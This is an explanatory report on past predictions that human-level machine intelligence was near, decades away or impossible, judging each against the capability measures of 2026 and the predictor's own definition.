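# Predictions That Machine Intelligence Was Decades or Centuries Away, and How They Have Aged

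## When can a prediction about machine intelligence be called wrong?

Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do every task, or nearly every task, at least as well as people can. Many writers call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence (AGI), often leaving out physical work. Nobody had built such a machine by December 2026. People have been predicting when it will arrive since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, with answers ranging from "within a few years" to "never". A timeline prediction states when it will arrive. A long forecast puts its arrival many decades or centuries away, and a short forecast puts it within about twenty years.

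People arguing about AI today often quote old predictions. Those who expect machines to match people soon can quote experts who called a feat impossible shortly before a machine did it, while doubters can quote researchers who promised thinking machines within a generation and missed. These examples are weak evidence until we know which of the predictions were wrong. That is hard to determine because many have not reached their date yet, and others describe no event definite enough to check.

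### Five claims that people run together

"Machines won't match us" can mean several things, and different events would refute them.

1. Machines can never do it. One working machine would refute this on the day it appeared. Waiting settles nothing in the other direction, because a thousand years of failure would still leave open that someone succeeds in year 1,001. Only an argument could establish the claim, for example a proof that no machine can carry out some part of human thought.

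2. Present methods cannot do it. This claim carries no date at all. To refute it, somebody has to reach the goal with the methods the speaker had in mind. Suppose a critic said in 1970 that programs built from hand-written rules would never handle ordinary language. A network that learned language from examples fifty years later does not refute that critic, who might even feel vindicated. The awkward part is deciding how far a method can change and still count as the same method.

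3. It is centuries away. Arrival at any earlier date refutes this, and nobody alive when the speaker said it will see it borne out. "Not for three hundred years", said in 1960, comes due in 2260.

4. It is decades away. Here the small words matter. "At least fifty years", said in 1970, came good when 2020 passed without such a machine. "About fifty years", said on the same day, was in trouble by the early 2020s for exactly the same reason. People who repeat old predictions often drop the "at least".

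5. It is near. This is the only claim that always fails by itself if nothing happens. "Within ten years", said in 1980, was wrong in 1990.

A count of failed predictions taken in 2026 will make the optimists look worse than the pessimists, whatever the quality of their reasoning. As long as no human-level machine exists, short forecasts keep failing as their dates pass, while almost all long ones have either proved right or not yet come due. When such a machine arrives, every outstanding prediction of "never", "centuries" or "not before" a later date will be proved wrong at once, and whoever made the most recent short forecast will look prescient, however many people had made the same forecast too early.

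Predictions also tend to come with reasons, which can be proved wrong long before the predicted date arrives. If someone said machine intelligence was centuries away because no machine would ever beat a chess champion, that reason failed in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. This should make everyone less confident in the predicted date, but it doesn't prove the date wrong.

### What a median year commits a forecaster to

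More recent forecasts are often given as probabilities. The figure usually reported is the median year, by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that machine intelligence will have arrived. For a group, it is the middle one of the members' answers.

If a forecaster gives machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2047, its arrival in 2030 would not show that the forecast was wrong, though a newspaper would probably write that it was off by 17 years. The probability rises by 40 percentage points between 2027 and 2047. Spread evenly, that is 2 points a year, so the forecast implied a 10 + 3 × 2 = 16% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, or about one in six. Things with a one-in-six chance happen often, and a forecaster for whom they never happened would be doing something wrong. Arrival in 2030 would refute a prediction of "not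 before 2100", because that prediction ruled out any earlier date.

A forecast that hasn't been refuted can still do worse than a rival. Suppose the rival gave a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2032, which is 8 percentage points a year. If machine intelligence arrives in 2030, the rival will have given that year four times the probability that the first forecast did. A reader who had trusted the two equally should then favour the rival by four to one.

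If 2032 ends with no machine, the evidence favors the first forecaster, though less strongly than an arrival would have favored the rival. The first forecaster had given that outcome 80% and the rival 50%, so the odds shift toward the first by a factor of only 1.6.

We usually check forecasters who give probabilities by seeing whether, over many questions, the events they gave a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. This doesn't work for the arrival of human-level machine intelligence, because it can arrive for the first time only once.

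### Why the definition decides the verdict

People often use "machine intelligence" to mean any of three events. The first is a machine passing a conversation test like the one the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The second is machines outperforming people at every task, and the third is machines replacing all paid work. A machine could fool the judge and still be very bad at keeping a company's accounts. A machine that could do every job would not immediately replace all workers, because employers would have to buy it, customers accept it and lawmakers allow it.

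Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on how machine intelligence is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as "a family of related concepts". It reports two medians, 69 years apart, from one large survey of AI researchers. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If both dates proved exactly right, someone who had predicted "not before 2100" would be wrong by about half a century under the first definition but right under the second.

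Smaller differences in definition matter too. Sarma and colleagues mostly use AGI to mean systems that can do *most* economically valuable work at or above human level. That is an easier target than *every* task, since a machine could reach it and still fail at many things. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, though. The same review finds that people with similar training who use the same data and definition still reach very different dates.

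The usual problem with older predictions is that they don't define machine intelligence at all. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, say that a forecast's target commonly needs to be "well specified and unambiguously evaluable" to be of value. They note that the most common target in earlier work was machine intelligence in general, which had no measure of progress, and suggest this may be one reason why most past attempts did badly. Without a definition, someone who made a prediction about "thinking machines" can also always avoid being proved wrong by adopting a stricter meaning of thinking.

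### Where machines stand in December 2026

Judging old predictions requires a measure of what machines can do now. The best known is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. It then runs an AI agent, meaning a language model with tools and a loop that lets it keep working, on the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, giving the agent's chance of success at each task length, measured by how long the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

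A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a human, and the machine typically needs much less time when it succeeds. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and was inconsistent on the rest.

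In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three full working days, for public models on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. The increase from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a slightly slower rate, about 4.2 months per doubling, but METR changed its tasks during that period, so the two endpoints are not strictly comparable.

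The November figure of 27 likely has a wide margin of error, because long tasks are expensive to test on people. In its January 2026 version of the measure, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours. This uncertainty hardly matters for judging predictions made decades ago. Lee's figure for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, is 30 seconds, and an error of a factor of two amounts to less than four months of progress at the current pace.

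The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary paid work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen about sixteenfold in thirteen months, but the best agent still fell short of the human professional on most of the projects.

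That remaining gap is one reason to say that human-level machine intelligence, in the sense of every or nearly every task, has not arrived. There are others. METR itself warns against reading even an eight-hour horizon as the ability to automate all jobs:

- Its human testers come to each task cold, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project well would often be much faster, so eight hours on METR's clock is less than a day of an experienced employee's work.
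- The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ widely.
- The tasks have clear instructions and a score that a program can compute. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade, and agents do worse on messy tasks.

The November report included some messier work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, had a similar result with tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the six models Hong tried, including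 the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the group's standard for an employee.

Figures from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. If agents succeed at slightly under half of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on this work is probably close to two hours, far below 27 hours.

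The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that the famous curves are misleading. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles tasks of only about nine minutes inside Google and sixteen inside OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's curve give figures 33 to 41 times higher. Naam acknowledges that part of this gap arises because an expert may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than METR's testers do, so the task lengths are not directly comparable. The OpenAI figure also depends on Naam's own adjustment for vague or unsolvable requests. But a tenfold correction would still leave more than a threefold gap, and Naam is likely right that tidy tests overstate what AI can do. This objection concerns how much AI still has to achieve, and it does little to support predictions that machines would never write working programs.

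None of these measures covers physical work, so a definition that includes plumbing and nursing is further from being met than the scores suggest. The scores can't be used to estimate how much further.

### The four verdicts

With that yardstick, four verdicts cover the predictions that people have made about machine intelligence.

- Refuted. The event happened when the speaker had ruled it out, or the deadline passed without it. "Human-level machines by 2000" is refuted.
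- Borne out. The event came when the speaker said it would, or stayed away for as long as the speaker said it would. "Not before 2000" is borne out, even if the speaker's reasons were poor.
- Not yet due. The date lies ahead and nothing has happened to settle the matter early. "Not before 2100" belongs here, and so do the forecasts of arrival within one to four years that some AI company leaders were making in early 2026. "Never" stays here for as long as nobody builds the machine.
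- Too vague to judge. The speaker named no event that two honest opponents could agree had happened. Most claims about "real" understanding end up here, unless the speaker said what a machine would have to do to show it.

We judge a prediction by the speaker's own definition of machine intelligence, even if that definition looks odd now. If the speaker gave no definition but clearly meant a machine with the full range of human abilities, the test is whether a machine can match people at every task or nearly every task. We call a forecast given as a probability right or wrong only if the probability was close to 0% or 100%. Other probabilities have to be scored, which can't be done fairly without many forecasts.

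## Who said machine intelligence was far off or impossible, and why?

Most people who said machine intelligence was far off or impossible gave a reason. Some held that no machine could ever think. Others objected only to the methods of their day, or believed that nobody knew how many discoveries were still needed. In the 2010s, some AI researchers judged the systems in their own laboratories too weak to worry about.

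The surviving quotations are a small sample of what people thought. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not state how fast their authors expected the field to progress. Many of those authors may have been doubters, who had less reason than enthusiasts to publish a date.

### Impossible in principle

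The oldest and most misused remark in this report comes from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She meant this to guard against exaggerated ideas of the machine. In the same passage she remarked that people tend to overrate a new thing at first and then, in reaction, undervalue it.

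Lovelace was describing only the Analytical Engine, but a century later people were quoting her as if she had ruled out originality in all machines. Turing (1950) separated the two claims. He thought Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe that the engine could think for itself, and that she had no obligation to claim it could. But the engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learned.

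Turing answered the broader claim, that a machine can never do anything new, only by observing that machines often surprised him, and he conceded that this would not silence a critic. Better evidence came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Nobody could have given the program the steps of the proof, because nobody knew them. This refutes the broader claim, though not what Lovelace said about the engine. A defender can still say, correctly, that programmers ordered the search, but on that reading her sentence no longer limits what a machine can find.

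Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon in Manchester, raised a different objection in a 1949 lecture. In a passage that Turing quotes, Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and also "know that it had written it". Turing replied by imagining an oral examination in which the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the poem, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an easy contrivance if its answers stayed that good. He also argued that anyone who still demanded proof of feelings would have no way of knowing that other people think.

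Language models now hold conversations of this kind every day, so they have met the half of Jefferson's demand that anyone can observe. The other half is too vague to judge, because Jefferson named nothing a machine could do to show that it had the feeling.

Turing also tried to explain why people made such claims. They said that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience or use words properly, usually without giving an argument. He thought they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. Many of these limits, he said, came from tiny memories, because machines that could store even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before. His explanation has held up well. In a 1951 radio talk, he said that speakers on the subject liked to offer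 comforting statements, such as "no machine could write good English", and declined to offer any himself.

The most technical case for "never" starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It runs as follows.

1. Take any consistent set of formal rules, F, that is rich enough to do arithmetic. Gödel showed how to build a sentence G that amounts to "the rules F cannot prove this sentence".
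2. If F proved G, then F would have proved something false. So if F is sound, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.
3. A computer works by fixed rules, so every computer has a sentence of this kind that it cannot prove.
4. A person looking on from outside can see that the sentence is true. So people can do something that no computer can.

Mortimer Taube, an American librarian, and J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, both argued from Gödel's theorem in 1961, though Turing had answered the argument eleven years earlier. He replied that nobody had shown human minds to be free of such limits, and that a person who beats one machine this way has beaten only that machine, since another might prove the sentence the first could not. Muehlhauser, who gave up on Taube's book after four chapters, found that Taube never deals with the obvious rejoinder that brains manage to be intelligent without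 violating Gödel's theorem, so a machine should be able to as well. Taube also seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, a claim already refuted by programs that learned to play draughts, which he admitted existed.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that Lucas's version assumes a real program is a perfect logician that instantly knows everything its rules imply. Real programs, like real people, reason a little at a time and make mistakes.

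The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and addressed Taube's difficulty directly by denying that brains face the same limit. He reasoned that since mathematicians can see that Gödel's sentences are true, the brain must do something that no computer can do, through undiscovered physics.

The problem is the word "see". A mathematician can show only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and the rules of F can prove that conditional statement too. Dropping the "if" requires knowing that F is consistent. That may be reasonable for a simple textbook system, but nobody can know it when F is supposed to be a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning, errors included. So the theorem does not show that people have an advantage over machines.

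It is too early to judge the prediction that machines will never be intelligent, but the Gödel argument gives very little reason to believe it. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Lucas's version puts no limit on what an intelligent machine could do. The most they could extract from it was a forecast that self-reference would cause trouble for advanced AI, which is a much weaker claim than impossibility.

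### The methods are wrong

The most substantial attack on AI in the 1960s came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. His brother was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, and according to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus through him as a consultant to evaluate its new AI programme, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, described a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties", and found it in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Much of the report is a check of published claims against what the programs had done:

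- Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw announced in 1958 that they had written a program that played chess. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves.
- A leading reviewer praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed. The theorem was the elementary one that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, and Pappus of Alexandria had given the proof around the year 300.
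- The geometry program's creator wrote in 1960 that hardly an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. By 1965 that date had passed without any.
- Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years. The easy problems had fallen quickly, and the remaining "few" turned out to be the hard ones.

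Dreyfus blamed a shared assumption that clever behaviour differs from simple behaviour only in being more complicated, so that more of the same programming would produce it. He argued that human beings have three abilities the programs lacked: they stay dimly aware of a whole background without checking it item by item, they tell what is essential in a situation from what is incidental, and they cope with ambiguity without first listing every possible meaning. In his view, computers could do the intelligent activities that don't need these abilities, but the others "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

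Dreyfus judged 1960s AI very well. Muehlhauser had expected to side with the researchers who dismissed him, but after reading Dreyfus's report he found its criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Armstrong and colleagues call the work "very prescient", and find this awkward because by any reasonable standard the founders of AI should have been the more reliable forecasters. Both verdicts were made with hindsight. Muehlhauser admits that the loose wording might have put off a reader in 1965, or that the reader might have assumed the experts had an answer. But the experts rarely responded, and when they did, they often misdescribed what Dreyfus had said.

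Seymour Papert of MIT answered Dreyfus at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing him of treating a failure to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. Dreyfus overreached here, because his report drew a conclusion about digital computers in general from programs that people had written by hand in about ten years. Muehlhauser thinks that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the day, and that other parts of the report make this clear. Even so, a reader who took the summary literally would have expected no ordinary digital computer to translate well or recognise faces.

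Chess shows the difference between the two claims. Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", which was a fair report on 1965. He said the obstacle was that the number of possible continuations grows exponentially, so a program cannot look at them all. Two years later an MIT program beat him. Deep Blue defeated Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching positions at enormous speed on digital hardware, without any background awareness of the board.

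Dreyfus's views on translation and pattern recognition have held up better, because the old methods never succeeded at either. The systems that did succeed were neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions or billions of numbers to fit examples rather than from hand-written rules. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of course slides, Wollowski (2024) revisited Dreyfus's four areas and judged that neural networks now outperformed people in all but problem solving. AI agents have since completed multi-hour software tasks, so that exception has shrunk considerably.

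These networks run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong if "computers of an entirely different sort" referred to the hardware, but close to right if it referred to the method of making a computer behave intelligently. In 1965 he gave funders good reason to stop expecting much from hand-written rules, and many of them did stop in the AI winter of the 1970s. He gave them no basis for predicting when machine intelligence would arrive, because the failure of one method doesn't show how long people will take to find another.

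Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reached a similar view with less hostility. In a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, Shannon said that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". Groups of components in such a machine would perform each function together, and no single component would have a simple job that anyone could describe. Shannon knew of very few devices like that and thought one might be very hard to invent. His description is a fair account of how a modern neural network stores what it has learned.

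Shannon was much more cautious about the artificial neural networks of the time. Writing in 1963, he estimated that the brain had about ten billion neurons (the modern figure is 86 billion), while the largest simulated networks had a few thousand. He said that even with ten billion parts, nobody would know how to connect them. He called the approach important in the long run but did not expect "spectacular results within the next decade or two" unless neurophysiology made a real breakthrough. The two decades ended in 1983, and his forecast was correct. He thought the problem of machines outsmarting people and taking over was "a long way in the future" and that people might never have to face it. That remark is too vague to judge, though most people would consider the 63 years since then a long time.

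Shannon warned about forecasts like these in the same article. He wrote that people are "inclined to extrapolate into the future along a straight line", while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so prophecies are "more often than not" far too conservative. If the number of components on a chip doubles in two years, a straight-line forecast gives 11 times the original number after twenty years, while continued doubling gives 1,024 times. Shannon added that prophets also miss sudden changes of kind, foreseeing faster trains but dismissing the aeroplane as too fanciful.

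The warning is sound for anything we can count, such as components or speed. It is harder to apply to intelligence, as Shannon's remark about connecting ten billion parts shows. A thousand times more hardware helps little while nobody knows how to use it. Over the twenty years after 1963, computers improved about as fast as an optimist could have hoped, but human-level machine intelligence did not arrive.

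### Nobody knows how many discoveries are missing

Turing is usually remembered as an optimist, and most retellings leave out his longest estimate. He gave it in a discussion with Jefferson, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the mathematician Max Newman, which the BBC recorded on 10 January 1952. According to the Turing Archive's *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, the Third Programme broadcast it on 14 and 23 January. Turing described a version of his test in which a machine has to convince a good part of a jury that it is a man. The jurors may say anything they like but must not be experts on machines. Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred", and Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

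In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot calls it a modern myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000. The confusion comes from his 1950 paper, where he made a weaker prediction. He wrote that in about fifty years, a machine would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

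Turing based the fifty years on a calculation. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well, and he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50, or about 1.1 billion digits, if they discarded nothing. Turing added that some faster method seemed desirable, and proposed building a simple machine and teaching it like a child.

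He gave no calculation for the hundred years, but his other remarks suggest that he believed a thinking machine was possible and had no idea how many steps remained. In the 1951 talk he said of programming a machine to think that "we know very little about it, and very little research has yet been done". He added that if a thinking machine came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. In the 1952 discussion he reported that the machine he had tried to teach learned very slowly and needed a great deal of help.

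Jefferson thought Turing still made it sound too easy. He told listeners that people had been promising an artificial man within "perhaps 3 or 4 or maybe 50" years since the seventeenth century. So people were already arguing in 1952 that short forecasts deserved distrust because earlier ones had failed.

Turing's fifty-year prediction, which concerned an easier version of his test, failed. At a contest in January 2000, judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. His hundred-year prediction, for a harder version, runs until 2052, according to Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers. Turing said "at least" a hundred years, so an earlier success would refute him. In 2026 this prediction also looks likely to fail, because Newman had asked only when a machine would stand "any chance", and today's language models surely stand some chance before a jury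 of non-experts.

John McCarthy, who helped found the field and named it "artificial intelligence", thought its timing depended mainly on discoveries that had not yet been made. He said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and he believed it would take "five to 500 years". Muehlhauser traced the Einstein line back through later versions and could find no earlier use of it. McCarthy had once been more confident about the timing. By another researcher's account, he founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. At the 1961 panel, he told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computers was "static". When Marvin Minsky offered bets on what machines would eventually do, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see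 it.

McCarthy's range of "five to 500" years runs from 1982 to 2477. He was right that machine intelligence would not arrive before 1982, and the upper end is still four and a half centuries away. We don't know how he would have spread his confidence over the years between. If he spread it evenly, the median year is about 2230 and the chance of arrival by the end of 2026 is 9%. But someone who says "five to 500" probably thinks in multiples, so that a wait of 5 to 50 years is as likely as one of 50 to 500. In that case the median year is 2027. The range could therefore support a short or a long forecast, which makes it honest but nearly useless for planning.

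Paul Allen, Microsoft's co-founder, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave the fullest version of the argument that machine intelligence depends on discoveries not yet made, in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2045 because computing power was growing exponentially. Allen and Greaves replied that faster hardware was not enough. Software would also have to improve, and that would first require a deep understanding of how human thinking works. They argued that this understanding does not grow exponentially, because scientists find more complications the more closely they study the brain, an effect they called the complexity brake. They expected people still to be wondering at the end of this century whether machines were about to surpass human intelligence.

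That date has not yet arrived, but one of the premises already looks weak. Language models acquired most of their abilities because researchers found a way to train networks on text and then did much more of it, without first working out how people understand language. The brake may well be real for brain science, but it doesn't seem to have held back AI. Allen and Greaves could answer that the abilities still missing will require that deeper understanding. Nobody can rule that out, but in 2011 they would presumably have said that fluent conversation required it too.

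### Today's systems are too weak to worry about

By the mid-2010s neural networks were improving quickly, and people outside the field had begun to ask whether machines might become dangerous. Several leading researchers replied that the question was premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had yet set foot on the planet, he argued, so there was nothing useful to do. Oren Etzioni, who polled AI researchers on the matter in 2016, made a similar argument.

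Ng's comparison gives no date, so we can't call it right or wrong. It is advice about priorities, and it assumes that the danger is distant and that we will have time to act when it comes closer. Someone could accept the first assumption and reject the second. Overpopulation on Mars would come with decades of warning, because people take a long time to arrive and multiply. The dispute was about whether AI would give that much warning.

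Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had led MIT's AI laboratory, gave fuller reasons in a September 2017 essay. Brooks (2017) says that AGI is of course possible in principle, but that people may not be clever enough to build it, and that in any case we are "far, far further away" from knowing how than many pundits suppose. He thought AGI research was stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense it had faced for fifty years.

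Two of the facts Brooks offered can be checked. One concerned the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists had known its complete wiring for about thirty years, but a project to simulate it was less than half finished. Brooks therefore advised anyone who hoped to upload their mind to a computer to put off dying for "another couple of centuries". This is the closest his argument comes to predicting a distant date, but it applies to copying a brain and is of little use for judging when machines that work in some other way might arrive.

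Brooks also wrote that no program in 2017 could understand a one-page program as well as a student in the first month of a programming course. He meant this to show that an AI that improves AI must be far off. He was right about 2017, but within nine years, sooner than he can have expected, AI agents were completing software tasks that take professionals several hours. That weakens his conclusion without settling the question, and his phrase "far, far further away" is too vague to judge. He did admit that he should be wary of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that an elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

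Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, recalls in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he used to think human-level AI was "plausible but decades to centuries away". The systems in his laboratory were so much less capable than people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from those systems, so he thought nobody could yet design safety measures for it. And he assumed that society would benefit greatly from AI long before safety became an urgent question.

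These are reasonable inferences from a weak system, but they all depend on the assumption, often unstated, that the next systems will improve slowly. Shannon had warned about this in 1963.

### The reversals of 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, and took them as a sign that it was still a long way from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he had changed his mind. The best systems had largely mastered language and were "essentially passing the Turing test, at some statistical threshold", which he had not expected at all. GPT-4 came next and was visibly better at reasoning.

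Bengio was most unsettled that the networks probably used the same design principles as before, with more computing power and more or better data. He had written papers arguing that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients that these networks lacked, yet the networks had improved at it without those ingredients. He had also been working for over two years on a training method that he thought might close the remaining gap. Together, these led him to change his estimate from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

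Counted from 2023, that range runs from 2028 to 2043, so it is not yet due. An arrival in 2027 or 2050 would fall in the 10% that Bengio left outside his range. He abandoned his older estimate because the evidence for it no longer held, but that estimate has not been refuted either. If he held it in 2019 and "decades" means at least two, the earliest arrival it allows is 2039.

In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Bengio said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, had also revised their estimates, to between a few years and a couple of decades (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). These estimates are for AI that equals or beats people on most cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work. The testimony also puts his own earlier estimate slightly lower, at between a few decades and a century. When people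 report a change of mind, their account of what they used to think can shift.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. Part of his reasoning, which Bengio repeats, is that identical copies of a digital network can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned almost at once. People have to explain things to each other, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second. Hinton had assumed for decades that brains were the better design, but came to suspect that digital networks might already be better in this respect.

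Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), gave a similar account in an interview that summer. He had thought machines that rival human minds were perhaps hundreds of years off, too distant to cause alarm. Then machines succeeded at chess, Go and translation in turn, and language models began to answer questions in fluent prose. He said the speed of this progress had overturned beliefs he had held for most of his life, and that it frightened him.

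It is striking that three eminent people changed their minds in one year, but they are a small and unrepresentative group, because news outlets report on scientists who reverse a lifelong position rather than those who see ChatGPT and keep their views. A reversal is stronger evidence when the person had committed to a specific expectation beforehand. Bengio had a better reason to revise his forecast than general astonishment, because he had said in print what he thought the networks lacked, and they improved without it.

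Even then, the three prize-winners disagreed about what remained to be discovered. According to Bengio's testimony, Hinton believed that the necessary ingredients were probably already known, while LeCun and Bengio thought that something was still missing in reasoning. In 2023, Bengio therefore still held the old argument that a discovery was missing, but he now suspected that researchers were close to making it.

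## What became of predictions that it would come soon?

The researchers Dreyfus criticised had given dates for their predictions, and almost all of those dates passed decades ago. The table lists the best-known forecasts from the field's early years, including those of Simon, Newell and Minsky from the last section, and of I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker.

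| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | A "significant advance" in one summer towards machines that use language, form abstractions, solve human problems or improve themselves | 1956 | Too vague to judge |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Refuted |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Refuted |
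| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Too vague to judge |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | 1967 | Refuted |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Refuted |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence within our lifetime | No fixed date | Too vague to judge |
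| Good, 1962 | Machines will design better machines and set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Refuted |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far cleverer than any person is "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen, but the stated odds were too close to even to call it refuted |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 | Refuted |
| Good, 1970 | The same machine as in 1965, "c. 1994 ± 10" | 2004 | Refuted |

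Simon delivered the four ten-year predictions in a talk he and Newell had written together. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it, including Simon's warning that successful programs were "still very few". One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, another found proofs of theorems, a third designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and a few could play draughts or rudimentary chess. Simon concluded from these programs that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected them "in a visible future" to handle the whole range of problems people had applied their minds to, but he gave no year.

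Two of the four events did happen, but they took about forty years instead of the ten Simon had expected. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and a computer program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, if that counts as an important theorem.

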